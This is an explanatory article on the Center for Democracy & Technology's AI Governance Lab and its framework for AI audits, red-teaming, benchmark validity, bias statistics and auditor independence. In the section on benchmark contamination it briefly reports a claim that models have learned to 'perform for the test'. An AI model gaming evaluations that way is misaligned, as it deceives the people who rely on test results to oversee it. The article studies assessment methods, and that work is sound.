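# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology's AI Governance Lab on assessing and auditing AI

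## The Lab and the purposes it distinguishes in AI assessment

The AI Governance Lab is a research group inside the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonpartisan nonprofit that has worked on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology since 1994. CDT is based in Washington and has a second office in Brussels. One of the Lab's main subjects is AI assessment, which covers any organised inquiry into an AI system or the organisation behind it. Examples include a company testing its own chatbot before launch and a journalist probing the same chatbot afterwards without asking permission.

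CDT announced the Lab in October 2023, while the White House was preparing an executive order on AI. According to *AI Regulation Heats Up*, a CDT newsletter from that week, the Lab would work directly with AI companies, support public-interest advocates and guide policymakers on standards. Its first funders included the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations and Siegel Family Endowment, according to Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks*.

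Miranda Bogen has directed the Lab from the start and is now also its chief technologist. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) recounts her earlier work in advocacy and industry. At Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, she co-wrote research showing that Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased outcomes. She later led responsible AI strategy at Meta, Facebook's owner. Kevin Bankston, the Lab's senior adviser at its launch, had also moved from digital-rights advocacy to Meta. Bogen's remarks in IAPP's *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab want to shape the policy conversation* explain much of what the Lab did next. She said that most people in the AI debate could agree on high-level concepts, but that the details of implementation would determine whether anyone held developers to account.

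In May 2024, CDT announced the Lab's first major report, on measuring demographic bias (CDT, 2024). In January 2025, the Lab published its main work on assessment in general, *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025). It sorts assessments by their goals, the breadth of their questions, and how much control the assessed organisation has over the inquiry.

### Five overlapping terms

People who call for scrutiny of AI usually use one of five terms. An audit is usually a somewhat independent assessment against a claim, rule or standard. An impact assessment is a structured account of how a system may affect people and society, which organisations often write before they deploy the system. Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful outputs or reveal weaknesses. Evaluation, the loosest term, often means a test of how a model performs or behaves, but some people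 also use it for a review of a company's practices. Assurance is outside verification meant to give others confidence in a developer's claims or practices.

These definitions describe typical use, but actual use often departs from them. Bogen points out that researchers have described audits, impact assessments and red-teaming as ways to identify risks. Audits typically involve some independent analysis, but what some people call an evaluation can involve nearly identical techniques. The title of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" and its subtitle uses "third-party assessment" for the same activity. CDT's own usage varies too. Bogen's report treats assurance as the outside checking of claims, while a CDT newsletter (2025) describes it as a field concerned with making sure that AI works as intended, a definition that would include most of engineering.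 By September 2026 the Lab had settled on "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses it for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify an AI system.

### Why the Lab thought the words mattered

In her May talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) recalls that when she started the Lab, people asked her what an audit was. Everyone knew they wanted one. She would have liked to answer that an audit is independent verification of a specific set of facts, but too many people used the word for something else.

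Bogen worries about unclear words entering laws and company policies. If a statute requires "red-teaming" without defining it, a company can run whatever exercise is easiest and truthfully claim to have complied, even if it found no risks and reduced none. She calls the result a checkbox exercise, and thinks it can be worse than an obvious gap because it gives false confidence. Her second concern, which gets less attention, is that policymakers might presume one kind of assessment is superior because, say, it is technical or independent, and leave the other kinds voluntary. Unclear terms also waste time when allies discover late that they wanted different things. Two groups might agree that auditing is important, then find that one meant measuring the social impact of a classifier (a program that sorts people or items into categories) and the other meant measuring chip capacity.

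Bogen discusses red-teaming in the most detail because the term covers two aims that call for nearly opposite designs. One aim is to discover unforeseen harms, which takes a broad and varied group of testers who are free to use the system as they choose in realistic situations. The other is to find out whether a particular safeguard works, which calls for specialists who know the behaviour they are trying to elicit. These specialists may also need a fixed protocol and an agreed definition of failure so that they can measure how often and how badly the safeguard fails.

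Suppose a company has added a filter to stop its chatbot explaining how to make a toxic gas. Two hundred members of the public, testing the chatbot however they liked, might discover that it gives dangerous medical advice in Spanish. They would learn little about the filter, since few of them would know what to ask. Ten chemists with a prepared set of requests could estimate the filter's failure rate without ever seeing the medical advice. Either exercise would satisfy a rule requiring red-teaming. A company can pursue both aims in one programme, as OpenAI did when it instructed GPT-4o's red-teamers to explore for new capabilities and risks and to stress-test the protections against known risks.

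Vagueness may not be the main cause of empty compliance. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at Center for Democracy & Technology*, Amy Winecoff, a fellow at the Lab, agreed that no industry-wide standard defines a legitimate audit, impact assessment, red-teaming exercise or evaluation, but she traced the harm to the market. Companies want audits that are good, cheap and fast, but they can't easily judge which ones are good, so thorough auditors come under pressure to cut corners to win business. On this account, buyers need a way to tell a good audit from a bad one, as well as a shared understanding of what an audit is for. Clear definitions stop a company from passing off one activity as another, but they don't guarantee that the activity is worth much. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, with a defined measure of bias, but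 CDT concludes that its scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

### The four goals

Bogen gathered the aims that researchers, advocates, policymakers and practitioners had stated or implied for AI assessments, and grouped them under four verbs: inform, evaluate, communicate and change. The four groups contain ten narrower goals. Many people had already tried to settle the definitions, and she left them open because she thought the effort distracted from what an assessment is supposed to achieve.

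She also matched each of the ten to one of the four functions in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Map means working out a system's context and risks, Measure means analysing those risks, Manage means acting on them, and Govern means setting the policies and responsibilities that support the other three.

| Goal | Narrower goal | NIST function |
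|---|---|---|
| Inform | Identify and understand a system's key characteristics or risks | Map |
| Inform | Gauge how large or common they are, to set priorities | Measure |
| Evaluate | Inform or trigger changes to the system's design or safeguards | Manage |
| Evaluate | Investigate whether safeguards are adequate | Measure |
| Evaluate | Determine whether a system or organisation meets a defined requirement | Govern |
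| Communicate | Spread awareness of the system and its impacts | Govern |
| Communicate | Demonstrate that an organisation meets expectations | Govern |
| Change | Motivate organisations to follow expected procedures and keep outcomes within acceptable bounds | Govern |
| Change | Make the case that someone must manage a harm already identified | Govern |
| Change | Enable legal challenge or enforcement | Govern |

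A hospital study in Bogen's report is a good example of an assessment meant to inform. The developers of an AI healthcare system worked with social scientists on an open-ended study of what happened when the system was introduced on the wards. They learned how much depended on the nursing staff, who interpreted the system's recommendations and passed them on, a role that a test of the model's accuracy would not have shown.

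To evaluate a system, an assessor needs some idea of what is good enough. The EU's AI Act provides one for high-risk systems. Providers must undergo a "conformity assessment", which checks whether they have put required procedures in place, such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. An assessor might check, for instance, whether the company keeps sufficient technical records. Bogen notes that this approach judges whether safeguards are adequate only by checking process. This is a weakness, because a company can keep good records for a bad system.

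Communicating covers assessments that have little in common except that someone outside the assessment learns the result. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, an ethnography of how predictive models affect poor communities in the United States, made the effects of those systems visible to readers with no technical background. A company also communicates when it publishes a favourable audit to establish its credibility.

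The best-known assessment aimed at change is Gender Shades, a study of commercial software that identifies a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The researchers compared error rates across combinations of gender and skin tone. By their own account, this narrow, comparable measure pushed three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially after the results came out. Other ways to seek change are more coercive, such as barring a system from the market until it passes a test or collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

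The verb "change" is a little misleading, since prompting a company to alter its system's design comes under Evaluate. Bogen uses Change to mean putting pressure on the people and organisations responsible, through their incentives, legal exposure and access to customers.

A single law can serve several purposes. California's SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess their models for "critical harms" such as mass casualties. The results could have triggered safeguards, including shutdown. Outside auditors would have checked whether developers complied, and the state's attorney general could have requested the audit reports and brought civil actions. Bogen interprets this design as serving three purposes: reducing risk, judging whether a company's internal processes were sufficient, and producing evidence for regulators.

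The match with NIST's functions is rough, as Bogen acknowledges. Six of the ten narrower goals fall under Govern, including all five under Communicate and Change. This imbalance is probably the best argument for a separate list. NIST wrote its framework mainly for organisations that manage their own risks, and an outsider gathering evidence to sue one of them fits only loosely under "Govern".

### Why developers and advocates want different things

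In practice, groups differ in which of the four goals they pursue. Bogen suggests that commercial developers likely see many of the goals as part of voluntarily managing business risk. Public-interest advocates want to understand AI's broader effects on society, and they want regulators to have what they need to prevent or remedy harms.

The two groups' positions largely explain this. A developer benefits from finding faults before its customers do and from having a credible outsider confirm that a product is safe. It has much less to gain from a document that a court could use against it. Advocates speak for people who usually had no say in the system's design. They can't order a company to fix anything, so they depend on publicity, regulators and judges, and an assessment that stays inside the company is of little use to them.

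Documents from developers and advocates fit Bogen's ranking of each side's priorities. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, presents outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, build confidence in them and supplement the developer's own expertise, "where appropriate". In Bogen's terms, that is evaluating and communicating, at the developer's discretion. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. The split is not absolute, though. Broadband Breakfast reported that by November 2026 OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside leading AI companies. Bogen's ranking is also an informed judgement, not based on a survey of developers or advocates.

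The purpose of an assessment affects how it should be designed. Bogen's example is the word "audit". Some people who call for audits want developers to show voluntarily that they meet a set of requirements, and written guidelines and a reasonably independent reviewer may be enough for that. Others want to lay the groundwork for enforcement, for example by having developers measure disparities that someone could later challenge under civil rights law. An audit of this kind may have to establish a specific pattern of facts, or show that a system's outputs crossed a threshold set in advance.

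These goals rest on differing theories of change, Bogen's term for assumptions about how an assessment will lead someone to act differently. Nearly all the goals depend on institutions responding in some way to what an assessor finds. Some people expect institutions to respond out of self-interest, others because of public embarrassment or the law. Bogen is not optimistic about testing alone. In September 2026, Broadband Breakfast quoted her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

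### What kind of evidence the report offers

*Assessing AI* synthesises other people's work. Bogen draws on academic papers, government reports, statutes and individual cases, and arranges them by her own judgement. In her 2025 talk she said that her team had analysed "probably like hundreds" of assessment efforts from industry, academia and government. *Assessing AI* does not explain how the team found these efforts, which ones it left out, or how it decided where each belonged. Two members of the Lab's original advisory committee, Deb Raji and Irene Solaiman, are lead authors of papers Bogen relies on, and Raji led several of them. This overlap is unsurprising in such a small field, but it means the Lab and its sources are not fully independent of each other.

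The list of goals also needs careful reading because it records what people have suggested assessments can do. Gender Shades gives some evidence that publishing a measurement can prompt companies to act. Many other goals on the list, such as using assessments to justify penalties for harms not yet named in any rule, are closer to hopes.

Bogen also makes the stronger claim that an assessment's ability to reach a given goal relates to how specific its question is and how independent its assessor is. This is plausible, and the individual cases make it more so, but she doesn't test it. It could be tested by having people who don't know the outcomes classify a few dozen completed assessments, then checking whether the classifications predict which companies fixed anything. In the talk, Bogen used the word "hypothesis" for the more modest idea that separating the types makes it easier to see which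 ones complement each other and who should carry them out.

The categories would need more precise definitions before anyone could run such a test. The main list of goals puts stirring up public pressure on companies under Change, but Bogen's discussion of exploratory assessments, the broadest of her four scopes, puts it under Communicate. Helping customers make informed choices also moves between the two headings. This is a minor problem for someone using the list to plan an assessment, but two researchers trying to classify the same audit would get different answers.

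For clarity, Bogen sets aside whether an assessment takes place before or after deployment, and whether it examines software alone, software together with its users, or an organisation's procedures. She accepts that these variables affect what an assessment can achieve. Timing alone could matter more than much of the rest, because a company can change a system most easily before launch, when nobody has yet seen how people will use it.

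## What an assessment asks and the standard it applies

Bogen sorts assessments first by their scope of inquiry, or how broad a question the assessor is trying to answer, and describes four levels. Exploratory assessments look for any harm a system might cause, and structured assessments go through a set list of harms. Focused assessments study one harm in depth or check an organisation against a procedural requirement. Specific assessments measure one thing against a defined metric, benchmark or requirement. She orders them from broad to narrow because people building a new system might naturally work in that order, and she warns them not to choose a metric before they understand the harm.

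### From open exploration to a single harm

Exploratory assessors ask what could go wrong. Nobody can fix an unnoticed problem, so they search widely, expecting to find surprises that will make developers rethink their priorities. Exploration was one of the two aims that OpenAI gave GPT-4o's red-teamers. Bogen thinks exploratory work suits new or general-purpose technology, and fields that settled too early on measures that leave out the people affected.

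The main danger is that testers miss the problems they were supposed to find. People who have never relied on welfare payments may not think to check how a chatbot explains how to appeal a benefits cut. Most of Bogen's remedies cost money: recruiting a varied group, paying them, providing translation and childcare, and telling them afterwards what the developer changed.

Structured assessments start from a list of what to look for. At DEF CON, a hacker conference, the organisers of a public red-teaming exercise directed participants to 21 categories of failure, including defamatory information, demographic stereotypes and bad maths. A shared list makes it harder to forget the basics and easier to compare companies' work. AI practitioners have also reported that without one they waste a lot of time debating what to prioritise. Some lists also carry political weight, which gives critics stronger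 grounds to object when a company ignores an item. For example, the EU's AI Act requires assessments that compare a high-risk system's likely harms with the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Lists of categories fail when they leave something out. Bogen compares the DEF CON list, in which six categories cover kinds of misinformation, with one from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The MLCommons list has no misinformation category, but it includes weapons and self-harm, which the DEF CON list lacks. *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (2024) argues more generally that such lists direct evaluators' attention. A company can then cite a respected list as its reason for not checking for anything the list omits.

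Focused assessors already know which harm worries them and want to understand it thoroughly. For example, academics and advocates have studied the pretrial risk tools that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. They started with numerical tests, then built a fuller account of how the tools perpetuate unfairness. For discrimination generally, Bogen says such an account should cover how human behaviour shaped the training data, how much discretion people have in applying a system's recommendations, and how the surrounding institutions respond. Arrest records used as training data, for instance, partly reflect where the police patrol. A thorough study is meant to help people manage the harm and show them where the usual tests fall short.

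Without an agreed method, though, a company can leave out the awkward part of a problem and still claim to have investigated it. Bogen also concedes that a jumble of analyses may be less useful for holding anyone accountable than one clear metric, even a flawed one.

An assessment's name does not reliably indicate its scope. Bogen lists the EU's conformity assessment as "focused" when the assessor compares a company's practices with a set of legal requirements, and as "specific" when the assessor checks for only one. She cites OpenAI's account of GPT-4o under three of the four scopes because the company combined open-ended exploration with tests on defined topics and had scientists probe the model's scientific abilities.

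### Turning a concept into a number

Many specific tests of AI descend from studies of housing discrimination. Researchers ran controlled field experiments to find out whether housing providers refused people, or offered them different terms, because of a protected characteristic such as race. The theory of change behind specific tests is that a clear result, measured against a known standard, is hard to ignore and can lead to a repair, keep a product off the market or support a penalty.

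Gender Shades is the best case for this approach. The researchers had wider worries about facial analysis, but by measuring only error rates, they showed the companies exactly what to fix. The narrow focus also limited what a fix could achieve, because an accurate system can still do harm, for instance when the police use it for mass surveillance.

Bogen calls the step from a concept to something measurable "operationalization". Doing this step badly undermines the rest of the assessment. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* discusses the use of health-care cost to represent medical need. People who need care but can't get it have low costs, so a system that ranks patients by cost will tend to give them low priority. An auditor who checked only how accurately the system predicted cost would miss this problem.

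The auditor's test in that example lacks validity, meaning it doesn't measure what it is meant to. The problem is worse with generative AI. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating it, argues that the concepts involved are abstract and that people dispute their meaning across cultures, languages and uses. This makes it hard to know what existing tests measure, and the paper urges machine-learning researchers to treat evaluation as a problem of social science measurement.

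In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give policymakers three questions for checking a result: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer similar questions. Companies and commentators who cite it as proof of general reasoning ability are making a larger claim, which needs more evidence.

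Amy Winecoff and Bogen discussed similar issues in a 2024 brief for the Lab, *Trustworthy AI Needs Trustworthy Measurements*. Bogen draws on it to warn that a number does not guarantee a rigorous method, and that measurements of a model alone are often only loosely related to what happens once people use it.

Two technical problems can make even a well-chosen test unreliable. The first is prompt sensitivity, meaning that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a language model's answers. Many evaluators don't allow for this. Comparing one answer from before a change with one from after it can't show whether the change made the difference, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a change affects a model's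 outputs.

The other problem is contamination, where test questions end up in the model's training data, so a good score may reflect memorization. Bogen notes that evaluators generally have few guarantees against this. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that models have learned to "perform for the test", which would weaken benchmarks even when the exact questions stay secret.

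One sensible way for auditors to check a benchmark is to alter its questions and see whether the scores change. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing the Audit* that these checks are fragile too, and that the way auditors implement them can itself produce the conclusion without anyone noticing.

### The size of a gap and the role of chance

Even with a good metric, the assessor has to decide how large a result must be to matter and whether it could be due to chance. The impact ratio, which New York City's hiring law also uses, shows why these are separate decisions. It is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group.

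Here are two invented employers.

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | 95% confidence interval for the ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.75 | Fails | 0.22 to 2.5 | About 0.64 |
| 4,600 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.92 | Passes | 0.89 to 0.95 | Below 0.0000001 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups really had the same chance of selection. The first employer fails the rule on almost no evidence, since one more selection from group A would have brought the ratio to exactly 1. The second employer passes, even though chance can't plausibly explain the gap. If it had selected group A at group B's rate, it would have selected 400 more people.

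The four-fifths rule concerns the size of a gap, while the p-value concerns whether chance could explain it. An auditor who reports only one can mislead people in either direction. US law partly accounts for this, since a legal challenge generally requires significance tests as well as the ratio. Bogen argues that cutoffs such as 0.8 for a ratio or 0.05 for a p-value may not correspond to anything meaningful, and so create false confidence.

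The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of comparisons. An auditor who compares twenty pairs of groups at the usual 5% cutoff should expect about one false alarm even if the system treats everyone alike. Wang's *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* devotes a section to this problem of multiple tests.

Winecoff's 2025 companion brief, *Hypothesis Testing for AI Audits*, explains how auditors can use this kind of reasoning and where it might fall short. The auditor starts from a default assumption, called the null hypothesis, and asks whether the data are strong enough to reject it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. The auditor's threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis determines how often the test wrongly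 flags a sound system or clears a bad one.

The choice of presumption can decide the outcome. If an auditor presumes that a hiring tool is fair, the employer with twenty applicants will nearly always be cleared, because so few people can't provide strong evidence either way. If the employer must instead show that the true ratio is above 0.8, the small employer fails for lack of data and the large one succeeds. Neither presumption is more scientific. Lawmakers should choose between them, because the choice determines who bears the risk when the evidence is uncertain.

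The same issue arises with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a weapon. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, point out that evaluators readily show what a model can do but rarely offer rigorous evidence of what it can't. They presume that the capability is present at some threshold rate and ask how much testing would justify rejecting that presumption. If a model fails in all of a hundred independent attempts, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

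A dispute involving Upstart, a company that uses AI in lending, shows how much these choices can matter. Upstart agreed to have an outside monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, examine its model for unfairness. The monitor tried to determine whether Upstart could use an equally accurate model with less disparate impact. According to Bogen, the two sides reached an impasse in 2024 over the proper and legally required method because they disagreed about how to account for statistical uncertainty.

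Suppose an alternative model narrows the gap in loan approvals but has an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher in testing, with a margin of error of 0.3 points. One analyst treats the difference as noise and calls the two models equally accurate. Another goes by the best estimate and calls the alternative worse. They disagree about whether the company has a fairer option that is equally accurate, even though they accept the same test results.

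Bogen advises evaluators to define the acceptable range of results before they run a test. That would prevent some of these disputes, or at least make them happen before anyone knows which side will benefit. Still, she expects scientists and courts to argue over methods for a long time.

Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), the Lab's guide to measuring bias, covers this subject. Companies often lack this information, and privacy law can make it harder to collect. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, many, but not all, privacy frameworks make exceptions for bias testing. Without demographic data, an employer can't calculate even the simple ratios in the table.

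### What narrow tests leave out

The Lab still accepts numerical measures. Bogen values specific tests because people outside the field can understand the results and compare them over time, and because even a flawed measurement can prompt a regulator to look further. But she objects to relying on them alone, because the question an assessor asks limits what they can find. A company that optimises one metric may also neglect the cause of the problem and make the metric meaningless.

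She therefore wants broad inquiry to continue alongside narrow tests, and wants assessors to report harms they notice outside their remit. She also wants affected people to help define, choose and interpret the metrics. They could well help with validity. For example, patients who have struggled to get treatment can explain why cost is a bad measure of need. It is less clear that affected people could have resolved the argument between Upstart and its monitor, who disagreed about statistical method.

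Critics of open-ended assessments complain that they lack rigour, because the assessors often have no proper sample or experimental controls and so can't easily defend their conclusions. Open-ended assessments also let a company choose which risks to examine, avoid the topics that would embarrass it most, and then use the exercise to justify a launch. Bogen accepts that both problems occur.

The complaint about rigour is strongest when someone uses exploratory work to show that a system is safe. One well-documented case proves, without sampling, that a harm can occur, but it can't show how common the harm is. A search that finds no harm is weak evidence that none exists. Narrow tests also give companies plenty of room to choose their own risks. Bogen notes that where no standard exists, the choice of metric can be opaque, arbitrary or gamed. The remedy probably depends more on who controls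 the inquiry than on how broad it is.

In January 2026 NIST, a US government agency, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for people who test language models with automated benchmarks. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. NIST acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

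CDT was one of 18 signatories to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The coalition welcomed NIST's effort but argued that the highest-stakes decisions are those made at the start, about what to measure. They warned that evaluators could follow good practice throughout and still miss discrimination if nobody had told them to look for it. The signatories asked NIST to recommend tests of both disparate treatment and disparate impact in areas such as housing, lending and employment. They also wanted evaluators to record whether their chosen benchmarks could detect such disparities.

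The letter's main evidence came from the Alliance's trial of the draft. The Alliance had several language models recommend homes to buyers, and looked for racial bias and steering, the practice of guiding people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. Staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented details and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The Alliance also found that its tests relied on another AI model to judge the answers, and would stop working if the provider withdrew that model. The letter gives no figures for how often the models steered buyers, so it is better evidence of the need for human checking than of how biased the models are.

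NIST and the coalition were partly addressing different questions, because NIST had set out to improve one instrument and the coalition wanted rules about when that instrument is enough. Several of the coalition's requests use the word "require", which doesn't quite suit voluntary guidance.

A later NIST draft, NIST AI 200-2, moves away from standard tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST published the draft in August, and it gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives. This could help a housing agency if no existing benchmark covers its main concerns. But a company that doesn't want to look for discrimination could also follow the method and not test for it.

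## Who should carry out the assessment

People often classify assessors as first, second or third party. *Going pro?*, a report on AI assurance by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), gives the usual definitions. A first-party assessor is a company examining its own products or practices, a second-party assessor has a contract with the company, and a third-party assessor has no such contract. Bogen uses these labels too, but she grades independence by how much control the assessed organisation has over which systems assessors examine, what questions they ask and what they disclose. She also considers whether assessors hope for a long relationship with that organisation or others like it.

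Her criteria distinguish between assessors who share the same party label. Many companies manage risk through "three lines of defence". Developers handle the risks of what they build, a compliance or risk team oversees them, and internal auditors check whether the arrangement works. All three groups are first-party, but an internal auditor whose job is to reduce business risk has less reason to approve a shaky product than a developer who wants to launch it. Similarly, two outside consultants are both second-party even if one can publish everything and the other needs the client's permission.

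### What assessors can see and say

Bogen divides the spectrum into low, moderate and high independence. Assessors with low independence usually have the most access. Company staff can examine a system before anyone outside knows it exists, question the people who built it, trace why it fails and test fixes. But they may need approval to pursue a question or share what they find, and companies often fail to act on bad results from internal tests. Lawyers may also discourage staff from documenting problems because a court could later demand the documents. Bogen concludes that this work can uncover risks and leave records for others to check, but by itself gives outsiders little lasting confidence.

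Some outside organisations also work at this level. Bogen's example is METR, a nonprofit that had helped leading AI companies design and run tests of their models. In 2024, Beth Barnes of METR warned people not to mistake that work for meaningful oversight.

Moderately independent assessors come from outside the company, have little stake in the result, and usually work under contract. They may see internal documents and unreleased products, and their approval gives some confidence that a company has made reasonable efforts. How much they can say depends on the contract. Even an auditor with full editorial control might soften a report to win the next job. Bogen also puts the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in this category. The institute is a government body, but the parties kept the terms of its pre-release testing secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how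 freely it could act.

Highly independent assessors, mostly journalists, academics and advocacy groups, choose their own questions and publish what they find. The company may not know about their work until it is published. Bogen expects the public to trust these assessors most. However, they generally have to wait for a product's release and can test only the public version. A system could pass their statistical tests for bias while relying on stereotypes that its outputs don't reveal. The assessors also may not notice if the company later changes the system.

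The confidence an assessment deserves also depends on what the assessor found. An outsider's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that none exists, because the problem could be somewhere the outsider couldn't look. Insiders can look there, but people tend to believe them only when they report a problem.

### Two audits of hiring software

Bogen compares two audits of companies that sell AI hiring tools. Each company had a formal agreement with the outsiders who checked its claims about bias.

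HireVue hired ORCAA, an AI auditing firm, to examine software that made predictions about job candidates from video interviews. HireVue released ORCAA's report only to readers who accepted a legal agreement. ORCAA did not state in the report how much influence HireVue had over the description of the findings, so readers can't tell whether HireVue interfered.

The other company, pymetrics, worked with academic researchers on what they called a "cooperative audit". Like ORCAA, the researchers examined one system using definitions and metrics set in advance, but they published the contract, the audit protocol, the data-sharing and non-compete agreements, and the budget. Pymetrics paid through a research grant to their university before they delivered the results, so it couldn't withhold the money if it disliked the results. The contract barred pymetrics from editing the findings or restricting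 their circulation, except to protect proprietary information. It also specified that the findings were not proprietary, so the company couldn't call an embarrassing result a trade secret.

The researchers' paper passed peer review and appeared at a leading academic conference, but other scholars still criticised it for apparent conflicts of interest. The contract addressed the most direct kinds of pressure, but the money still came from the company under audit, and researchers could still hope for similar grants later. Being free to publish every answer also doesn't let researchers investigate questions outside the agreed scope.

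Bogen does not compare the accuracy of the two audits, and two cases are too few to show that better contracts lead to better findings. The main advantage of the pymetrics arrangement is that sceptics can read the terms and judge for themselves how much influence the company had.

### A reviewer backed by a court

In 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department had accused it of discrimination in delivering housing adverts. Under the settlement, Meta had to hire an outside reviewer to check its quarterly compliance reports against metrics the two sides had negotiated. Meta could propose the reviewer, who had to have expertise in algorithmic fairness and no previous involvement in the matter. If the government objected, it could ask the court to choose someone else. The agreement also listed the information Meta had to give the reviewer, and allowed the court to settle disputes.

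The reviewer therefore had inside information, but Meta did not have the final say over who did the job or what they saw. The definitions in *Going pro?* would make anyone under contract to Meta a second-party assessor, just like a consultant Meta had hired for its own purposes. Bogen, however, discusses the reviewer under high independence because the role came out of a legal process.

Meta's settlement also avoided the problem that had stalled Upstart's monitor, who could not agree with the company on a method. Meta and the government wrote the metrics into the settlement, so they resolved most of that disagreement in advance. But the reviewer's task was then limited to checking compliance with those metrics, which could have left out a different kind of discrimination in the same advertising system. This limit doesn't fully meet Bogen's own description of high independence, which includes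 freedom from constraints on scope. She also describes the settlement's terms without evaluating its results, and she is a former Meta employee, so the case is better evidence of how to design such a role than of how well it works.

### Paying and policing auditors

Few assessors will have a court's backing, so Bogen lists ways to make contracted assessors more independent. An auditor's pay should not depend on the findings, and companies should have less control over how the auditor describes and circulates them. Auditors with privileged access need more freedom to share bad news. Whistleblower protection would help people expose improper tests or an improper relationship between auditor and client. An outside forum could settle disputes about access and methods, as the court could for Meta.

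Bogen also suggests limiting the other services that auditors can sell to their clients. She takes this idea from the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Without such a limit, an auditor who earns $100,000 from an audit and $1 million from consulting for the same company has a strong reason not to upset it.

An auditor paid a fixed fee may still want repeat business, and competition may make that problem worse. Bogen wants a healthy market of auditors so that companies don't become locked in to one. But a company that can switch easily can also replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for leniency. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and make people wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. They call for urgent work on payment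 models that leave auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

If outside assessors must refuse payment from the companies they examine, someone else has to pay them. Bogen notes that experts have encouraged regulators to consider public funding for researchers and affected communities. Public funding would free assessors from needing clients, but they might then worry about offending a government that wants its AI industry to grow.

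Bogen's remedies also include accreditation and professional standards, which *Going pro?* examines in detail. That report was a joint project of CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, though people sometimes attribute it to the institute alone. Groves works at the institute, but the other two authors, Winecoff and Bogen, work at CDT, so the report extends the Lab's own thinking and isn't an outside check on it.

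Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about a system's performance and risks, and that its practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each a practitioner needs and how to apply it.

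The interviewees also disagreed about who should certify individuals or accredit the organisations that employ them, and some doubted that certificates would make practice consistent enough to improve it. Some wanted technical standards because they make the job clear and consistent, while others had found that standards restrict what an assessor can examine and conclude.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, since assessing lending systems requires different knowledge from assessing social media. They also want the industry to develop shared ethical norms. With governments turning against regulation, they suggest explaining to clients how assurance can help them win customers and revenue, as well as how it supports accountability. This may well persuade more companies to pay for assurance, but it could also attract clients who mainly want a favourable result. Ethical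 norms alone seem unlikely to protect an auditor who has to give those clients an unfavourable one.

Fifteen interviews can show what people in the field disagree about, but not how common each view is. Some of the interviewees also stand to gain if assurance becomes a recognised profession. Brundage and colleagues would add stronger discipline through a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They model it on the body that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States.

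### Combining scope and independence

Bogen places assessments on a grid according to how independent they are and whether their questions are more exploratory or more specific. For example, engineers who calculate the impact ratio of their own hiring tool are doing specific work with low independence, while a journalist who spends a month looking for anything wrong with a chatbot is doing exploratory work with high independence.

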